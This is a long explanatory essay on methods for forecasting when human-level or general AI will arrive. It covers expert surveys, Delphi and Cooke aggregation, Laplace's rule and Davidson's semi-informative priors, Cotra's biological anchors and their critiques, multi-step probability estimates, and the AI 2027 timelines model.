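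Todd is himself a panelist and calls some of his forecasts "rushed". AI progress had sped up in 2024, and when he started forecasting he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often answered about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who saw only his number would take it for a prediction of moderate progress, when he was undecided between fast and slow.

Other respondents' reasons seem to have little to do with the dates they gave. Before asking about HLMI, Müller and Bostrom had people choose the research approaches that would contribute most to it, partly to make them think about what it would take. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 33% methods that are "currently completely unknown". These choices didn't correlate with the dates, though one would expect people who think the key idea is still missing to predict a longer wait than people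 who think existing methods are enough.

Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% told AI Impacts that their view on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot".

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a certain amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest by the end. People in medicine and technology planning have used Delphi many times since.

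People who respond to the AI Impacts survey answer once and alone. A Delphi version, in which they would see each other's reasoning and revise their answers, could catch misunderstandings, such as taking the question about occupations to be about when automation is adopted. It might not bring agreement on the substance, since experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had months to argue and still ended far apart. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the group was right, because people in a Delphi study may move toward the group to avoid standing out.

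Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method for combining experts' estimates without requiring them to agree. He gives the experts test questions from their field whose answers he knows but they don't. For each question, they give three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. He then gives more weight to the experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, and often none to the rest. Analysts have used this method for reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

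With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about two of the true answers outside their 5–95% range. If eight fall outside, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss at least that many in only about one in 2,400 such tests. Statisticians have argued over how much better Cooke's weights perform than equal weights on questions not used to set them, but the method stops a confident expert with a poor record from counting as much as everyone else.

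For the three forecasters above, this method could produce almost any estimate between 1% and 50%, depending on who did best on the test. The organizers would have to choose the test questions. Questions about benchmark scores are easy to check and would favor people who understand how fast models improve, while questions about jobs and economic growth would favor those who understand how slowly companies change. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work cheaply, so the test should include questions about robots and their costs, on which a different set of experts might score best.

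## Starting estimates from the record of past research

A forecaster can also estimate how hard AGI is without asking AI experts. Researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s, and the history of science shows roughly how long other ambitious projects took. The forecaster can use these two facts to set a prior, then update it based on what AI systems have done.

### Laplace's rule of succession

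The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the outset. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for tomorrow, or 80% after three sunrises. This formula, called the rule of succession, gives the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

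A forecaster can apply the rule to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial. People usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After n years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the next year is 1/(n + 2). At the end of 2020 that was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

Laplace's rule gives absurd results for 1956. With no failures yet, it gives the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance for the first ten years is 99% if each trial lasts a month and 83% if each lasts two years, although the evidence is the same. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. This ignores what people already knew in 1956, that ambitious research usually takes a long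 time, so the 20% for 2036 is also too high.

### Davidson's semi-informative prior

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first one. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

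If the first-trial probability is 1/X, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1/(X + n). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The chance that the next m years all fail is

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1).

Each denominator except the last cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m). The chance of success within the next m years is therefore

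m/(X − 1 + n + m).

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and no research has been done yet (n = 0), the probability of building AGI within m years reaches one half at m = X − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means even odds of building AGI within the first 299 years.

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) counts 65 years without AGI up to the end of 2021, with 15 years remaining until the end of 2036.

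| First-trial probability | Even odds within | Chance in 2022 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1/67 | 18.5% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/165 | 8.4% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/365 | 4.0% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1/1065 | 1.4% |

Davidson favours values from 1/1000 to 1/100 and picks 1/300 if he has to name one.

The table shows that the long record of failed attempts is a weak, though common, argument that AGI must be far off. For a forecaster who started with a yearly chance of 1/1000, 65 failures only lower it to 1/1065. This forecaster's estimate of 1.4% is low because, even before anyone had tried to build AGI, they expected it to take many centuries. The failures lower the estimate much more for a forecaster who started out optimistic.

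The formula also depends on how firmly the forecaster holds the initial credence. Davidson expresses this as a number of "virtual successes", v, which the formula above sets to 1. In general, the chance in the next year is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With v = 0.1 the chance drops to 1/600, with v = 1 to 1/150, and with v = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson considers 1/600 an overreaction, because someone who expected a 1% chance each year shouldn't be very surprised by 50 failures. He also finds v = 10 too stubborn, and he prefers values from 0.5 to 1. Within that range the choice makes little difference: at 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 changes his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. (His figures are slightly higher than those in the table because he counts from the end of 2020.)

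The starting date can matter more. At 1/100, the estimate rises from 8.9% to 12% if the count starts in 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain first became affordable to a very rich buyer. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would lower it to 0.22% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only about 140 modern years, and the estimate is 5%.

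### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting trials in calendar years leaves out how much research people do each year, so Davidson also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total AI research done so far. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI requires, and so gives each doubling of that total the same initial chance of being enough.

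The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so Davidson counts one trial a year for a field that grows at this rate. He estimates that AI research grew by about 11% a year, so he counts about 2.5 trials a year for AI. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then contain 160 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 contain 40 more trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. That is about twice the estimate from calendar years, not 2.5 times, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

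He does the same with the computing power used in the largest training run. To compare it with research, he uses an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. He assumes that the total amount of research roughly doubled in that time, and concludes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computing power. After averaging this approach with others based on estimates of the brain's computing power, he arrives at a 15% chance of general AI by 2036.

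For his overall estimate, Davidson gives a weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduces the weight of the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most probable. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Between his cautious and aggressive assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100. He set the weights by intuition, so the ranges show what follows from assumptions he finds reasonable and are not statistical margins of error.

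### Choosing the reference class

The first-trial probability affects the estimate more than any other input, and Davidson bases it on reference classes. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The shorter version, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives examples such as the atom bomb and antibiotics. Physicists built the bomb by 1945 although they hadn't known about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and most of today's classes of antibiotics reached patients between 1900 and 1962.

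Davidson acknowledges that he chose these cases because they succeeded, and the resulting bias could be large. If half of all such projects succeed within 75 years, the formula gives a first-trial probability of 1/76. But if there were three comparable projects that never succeeded for each success on the list, only one project in eight would have succeeded within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would be about 1/526. Davidson tries to correct for the bias with his more conservative figure of 1/300, but he has no count of the failures.

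An optimist could also make each success look faster by counting from a later starting point. The computer, for example, took about a century from Charles Babbage's designs, but less from any later start. A pessimist could fill the list with ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested a class of this kind, though it also included flying to the moon, which succeeded. A list made before the outcomes were known would be harder to game. Davidson proposes listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century and checking how many were developed, but he leaves this for future research.

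Another class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two in the past 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That rate implies a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year. However, he assumes that such changes are more likely when technology advances faster, which raises the chance in modern times to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 per year. This is an upper bound for AGI, because the next transformative technology could be something else.

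The ceiling depends on what counts as transformative. Adding electricity and the computer to the list doubles it, while counting only farming as comparable to AGI halves it. Two cases are also a very small sample for estimating a frequency. AGI belongs in this class only if it will transform society, so a forecaster who expects companies to adopt it slowly has less reason to use the class.

As a check, Davidson considers the other technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If ten of them would be as transformative as AGI and each had a 10% chance of success within a decade, we should expect one such transformation every ten years, which is far more than we would expect from history. He expects no more than one every twenty years, so he caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100. But he puts little weight on the exact figure because it depends on how many technologies he counts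 as comparable.

The best data are about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) tracked conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014. About half were resolved within 100 years, and the chance of a resolution stayed roughly constant. Davidson uses a chance of 1/170 per year, which gives AGI a 6% chance by 2036. He considers this reference class the least informative, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. It is most relevant if AGI lacks only a single deep insight.

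The list may also be biased towards harder conjectures, because mathematicians quickly settle many that never become famous enough for Wikipedia. The rate may no longer be constant either. According to Fortune (2026), an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture in July, which had been open since 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning. The half-life of 100 years describes how fast people solved such problems without this kind of help from AI.

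Nobody can estimate the new rate from news stories about AI proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI models as good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." The old Wikipedia list would be a fairer test, because AI Impacts chose the conjectures before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. But if AI caused the increase, even a much higher rate would be poor evidence about the difficulty of AGI, and it would be better to treat the proofs as direct evidence of what AI can do.

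### Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude

Davidson's formula allows for the possibility that AGI takes thousands of years. A forecaster who is confident that a very large amount of effort would be enough can instead spread their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, up to that amount. If there are 12 orders of magnitude, each starts with a 1/12 chance of being the one in which AGI arrives. Once developers have gone through 4 without success, 8 remain, and the next has a 1/8 chance. If AGI doesn't arrive in that one either, the one after it has a 1/7 chance.

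Each failure therefore raises the chance for the next step, whereas in Davidson's formula each failure lowers it. Someone who is sure that their keys are in one of a desk's 12 drawers becomes more hopeful about the next drawer with every empty one, while someone who suspects that the keys aren't in the desk becomes less hopeful. If the forecaster reserves 20% for the possibility that 12 orders of magnitude aren't enough, the chance for the next order of magnitude is 1/11 instead of 1/8.

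This works only if the forecaster spreads their credence evenly over orders of magnitude of effort. If they spread it evenly over the amount of effort, 90% of it would fall in the last factor of ten, and the next step would have almost no chance.

The upper endpoint matters most. In the example without a reserve, the lower endpoint makes no difference once developers have passed it, because the probability is spread over only the 8 remaining orders of magnitude. Raising the upper endpoint by 4 orders of magnitude reduces the chance for the next order of magnitude from 1/8 to 1/12, and lowering the endpoint by 4 increases that chance to 1/4.

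Davidson takes his endpoints from colleagues' estimates of biological computation. The lower is 10²¹ operations, roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and the upper is 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. He reserves 20% probability for amounts above that, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude in between. Training GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, had covered about 2.7 of them. If developers spent $100 million on a training run by 2036 and computing became 100 times cheaper, they would cover about 3.3 more, which gives a 15% chance of AGI. If they spent $100 billion, the chance would be 29%.

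Lowering the upper endpoint from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵ would raise the 15% to about 23%. No experiment has shown where the upper endpoint should be, so forecasters have to choose it. An even spread can look neutral even though most of the judgement went into choosing that endpoint. Forecasters should therefore explain their choice and show how the result changes with other plausible endpoints.

### Trials, missing steps and visible progress

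Some critics object that the "first trial" has no clear meaning, because nobody in 1957 had a real chance of building AGI. Similarly, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece would have failed to make an electric light however long they tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. A roughly constant chance of success per trial fits only the much later stage when Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with a small chance of working.

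Davidson answers that a forecaster can start the clock later, or can stop thinking about trials and treat the formula as a statement about total effort. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means even odds of success within 299 years of research. This is a good answer because it's easier to judge whether 299 years is a sensible guess for an ambitious technology than to judge the chance of success in 1957.

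He also tried versions in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25%, the same as a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one breakthrough, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with 100. The estimate rises because needing several breakthroughs makes success in the early decades very unlikely, which shifts more of the 25% to later decades.

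These results hold only if the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are still missing. Suppose they know that three independent breakthroughs are missing, and that researchers have worked on each since 1956. Even Laplace's rule, which gives relatively high probabilities, gives each only a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson's extensions therefore answer the objection that AGI takes many steps, but they don't address the possibility that we know something about which steps remain.

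Davidson agrees that the formula ignores visible progress, which he intended. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much research and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI hasn't arrived. He means the result as a starting point, and wouldn't use this method where people can measure how close they are to the goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip. When he wrote the report, he thought that ignoring progress made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

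### The estimate in December 2026

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually every cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It probably still doesn't exist. At the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without it, and 10 will remain until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.0% five years earlier. Almost all of the drop comes from having fewer years left. The calculation ignores that AI systems solved research-level mathematics problems during those five years. Ignoring progress now makes the estimate much too low, although Davidson expected it to make the estimate too high.

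The 2.6% estimate is still useful for showing how much a forecaster's conclusion depends on recent progress. It is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 37. A forecaster who starts there and now gives AGI by 2036 even odds must think that the progress so far is about 37 times more probable if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If the forecaster starts from Davidson's overall 4.6% instead, this likelihood ratio is about 21.

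The formula may also still suit a part of the problem where nobody can measure progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks the only thing missing for AGI is a way to learn from as little data as people do, that researchers have worked seriously on this for 10 years, and that similar problems have a 50% chance of being solved within 49 years. The chance of a solution in the next 10 years is then 10/(49 + 10 + 10), or about 14%. The forecaster would still have to justify the choice of similar problems, and drop the formula once AI systems showed measurable progress on this one.

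## Estimates built from requirements and steps

Davidson's formula doesn't account for what building general AI would require. Some forecasters estimate a requirement, usually for computing power, and work out when developers will be able to meet it. Others list everything that has to happen first and multiply the probabilities. Both methods are more detailed than a starting estimate from past research, but they still depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

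### Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson took the endpoints for his even spread from the work of Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computing power to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power was needed, so she used six estimates based on brains and evolution, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI explains the model step by step.

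Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would need with the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What training would require | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
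| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The medians differ by 13 orders of magnitude. Even the lowest median was out of reach in 2020, at about 100,000 times the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3.

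The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that runs a company, and each change then takes far more computing to evaluate. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the model. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be enough.

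The next step is to estimate when someone can afford these amounts. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two to three years. Ignoring the limits on these trends, the computing a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows each year by a factor of

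2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.5.

The medium-horizon anchor is about 3 × 10¹¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from 2020, developers would take 29 years to reach that level, arriving in 2049.

Cotra's full model does this for every anchor, with a spread of possible values around each median, and takes a weighted average of the results. It gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the curve was too high for early dates, because of obstacles she hadn't foreseen, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

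### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) pointed out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people had tried this before. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from how the retina works that a brain does 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers were that fast in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI.

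Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computing the brain uses is a poor guide to how much engineers will need to build AGI, because brains and AI systems use computing so differently. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does, because we know that neurons and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks comparing numbers of operations seems more sensible only because we know less about how brains and AI systems use them.

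On this account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Cotra included a rate at which algorithms improve, but Yudkowsky suspected that such a "tunable" number lets a forecaster arrive at any date that feels right. He also argued that if the rate were correct, someone with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power could have built a professional-level Go program. He found that hard to believe, since deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

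This is a good reason to distrust the 2050 date, but the model can still serve as a rough upper bound, because training one enormous network is a brute-force method and researchers may find a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, used the model this way on his blog Cold Takes, noting that at Cotra's rates even the most extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century. A forecaster who accepts only the upper bound has reason to doubt that AGI is centuries away, but no reason to prefer 2050 to 2030.

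### The parameter that was wrong

Scott Alexander checked Cotra's assumptions against five years of data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she didn't account for developers also running training for longer. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 4 times and 243 times, respectively.

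Altogether, Alexander estimates that "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. The gap may be larger for later years, since Cotra's trends after 2025 combine to give a factor of only 2.5. At 10.7 times a year, getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes 11 years instead of 29, which moves the date from 2049 to 2031.

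Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this parameter. She relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, whose figures amount to a halving every 16 months. She slowed the rate because researchers can work directly towards a narrow test but not towards a transformative model that doesn't exist. Without her adjustment, the same calculation gives 2043, so most of the error came from the study. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy.

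More recent estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three for language models, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. But this rate may not be independent of growth in computing power. MIT FutureTech found that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that save more computing in larger training runs. If companies stopped building larger data centres, progress in algorithms would then probably slow too, and a forecast that changes only one of the two rates would be wrong. The finding also supports Yudkowsky's doubt that old methods with extra computing power could have matched new ones.

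The strange anchors mattered much less than critics expected. Alexander notes that the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. Errors in the requirement also matter less when growth is fast. A 1,000-fold error in Cotra's requirement moves the date by 7.5 years at her growth rate but by only 3 years at the actual rate.

Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, gives AGI in about 2030 with John Crox's updated inputs. Alexander attributes this date to the measured growth rates Crox put in, but those alone brought Crox's date only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computing needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. He acknowledged that this percentage is hard to ground in data.

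Nobody can yet say Cotra's median was wrong, because she forecast a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) still considered 2050 a reasonable date for that. But her growth rate was wrong whatever happens by 2050, and her model allowed too little uncertainty about it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, had complained by 2022 that Cotra used single values for such rates. If she had used a range that included 200% a year, her probability of AI by 2030 would have been more than 8%.

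### Ten steps to 0.4%

Having enough computing power doesn't guarantee general AI, so a forecaster can list the other requirements. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already widely used. They estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

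| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
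| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The answer would still be only 1.1% without the five possible derailments, which get a lot of attention. The lowest probability, 16%, comes from another biological anchor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the rate behind Davidson's lower endpoint. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need a rate within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by no more than two within 15 years. Yudkowsky's objection to comparing brains with computers therefore applies here too.

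Any product of ten probabilities is sensitive to small changes in them. If every step has the same probability p, the result is p¹⁰:

| Each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first row matches Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. Few people can tell by intuition whether a step's probability is 90% or 95%, yet using 95% instead of 90% for every step nearly doubles the final estimate.

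### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. People who make this mistake treat the steps as unrelated, or leave out other routes to the same result. They may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Yudkowsky has argued that Joe Carlsmith made this mistake in a report that estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps.

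In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which is about the chance of clearing six hurdles with even odds at each, but Trump won. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to clear the fourth.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI research is equally likely to be in a "fast" world, where each of ten steps has a 95% chance, or a "slow" one, where each has 65%. Every step then has an 80% chance when considered alone, and multiplying gives 11%. But the correct answer is

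½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%.

After nine successes, the forecaster would be almost sure of being in the fast world and should give the tenth step a probability of 94%. To calculate the product correctly, they have to imagine nine successes that haven't happened and work out how those successes would change their beliefs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these charges. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny making either mistake. They say that their steps cover any kind of algorithm, and that their only firm assumption about the route is that AGI by 2043 will run on transistors from expensive factories. They also adjusted their probabilities for the success of earlier steps. For example, they assume that in a world close to AGI, people build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do today, but the risk of war and strict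 regulation is also higher.

Critics were not satisfied, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and AI that is good at research could help design cheaper robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the correct answer is one half. Sanders replied that conditional probabilities account for this, and that the 16% already allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

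He is right in principle, because a correct chain of conditional probabilities gives the correct answer however the steps are connected, provided every step is necessary. But the conditional probabilities are hard to judge. Sanders agreed, for instance, that slow learning would hardly matter if the algorithms came soon, but would be a serious obstacle if they came in 2038. The 40% for that step therefore has to average over every year in which the algorithms might arrive, and the table doesn't show how to do that.

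The strict definition is also part of why the estimate is low. An AI that did all cognitive work but cost $100 an hour would not meet it, nor would one that worked cheaply but had no robots. So a 0.4% probability of transformative AGI is compatible with a much higher probability of AGI under most other definitions.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with simulation code and research appendices, which included a timelines model. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company faster and more cheaply than they do.

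One version of the model starts from time horizons, which the testing organization METR measures. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder needs and how quickly horizons double. They assumed in some simulations that every doubling takes equally long, and in others that each takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that doublings might speed up because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project.

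If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T months.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

| Increase needed | Equal doublings of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 90 months | 40 months |
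| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was that this curve nearly determines the answer but has little evidence behind it. As the table shows, making the starting horizon a thousand times shorter delays the predicted arrival by less than a year. The model also assumed that AI would speed up research well before it could do all the coding, and titotal argued that running the model backwards with this assumption gave results that didn't fit past progress. titotal also objected that the team had presented a model with so many guesses as rigorous research.

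The team had worked with titotal before the critique appeared and had already updated the model, but titotal thought the update addressed only some of the objections, not most. The team accepted some of the remaining criticism but defended their use of intuitive estimates, saying such estimates are common and often useful, for example in intelligence analysis. This is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it doesn't answer the objection to the curve, because a forecaster who relies on intuition still has to tell readers which intuition produced the date.

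In December 2025, the team replaced the model with one that simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems contribute to research. The new model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective computing power automated coding requires. It predicted full coding automation about three years later than the old model did, mainly because the team now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. The web version has five main sliders for the most important parameters, and readers can switch off some features to see their effect.

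### What detail adds to a judgement

People who enter different numbers into the same model can get very different dates. Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more correct and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

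A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly suspected that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander doubts this because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, which left her little choice. The commenter answered that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She evidently had some freedom in setting the other parameters, but this doesn't show that she used it to reach a date she had already chosen.

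A detailed model lets other people test its parts separately before anyone knows the outcome, though the detail can't make a guessed parameter more accurate. Alexander could find Cotra's main error by comparing one rate with new data, but nobody could have checked a survey answer of just "2050" that way. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to routinely test influential models by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with events.

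A model also shows which disagreements affect the estimated date most. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI 2027 team guessed that AI needs a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. Going from two weeks to four months takes three doublings, or 15 months if each doubling takes five months. Switching between equal and shrinking doubling times in the table above changes the date by 16 months if ten doublings remain, and by more than four years if twenty remain. People who disagree about the date would therefore learn more from studying whether doublings are getting shorter than from refining the estimate of the horizon AI needs.

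## How much a working prototype should change the estimate

Cotra and AI 2027 estimate what a future system would need. A forecaster can also learn from a prototype, which has some of the wanted capability or has it only under limited conditions, like a car that drives itself on an empty motorway. How much a prototype should change an estimate depends on how often dead-end designs still produce working prototypes.

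### Success, failure and the best of five

Suppose a forecaster is 20% confident that a certain design can be extended to AGI with more work of the same kind. A laboratory is about to build a prototype. She expects the prototype to succeed with probability 0.8 if the design can be extended and 0.4 if it can't, since many designs do something impressive and then stall. A success would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so her odds of 1 to 4 would become 1 to 2, or 33%. A failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3, so her odds would become 1 to 12, or 8%.

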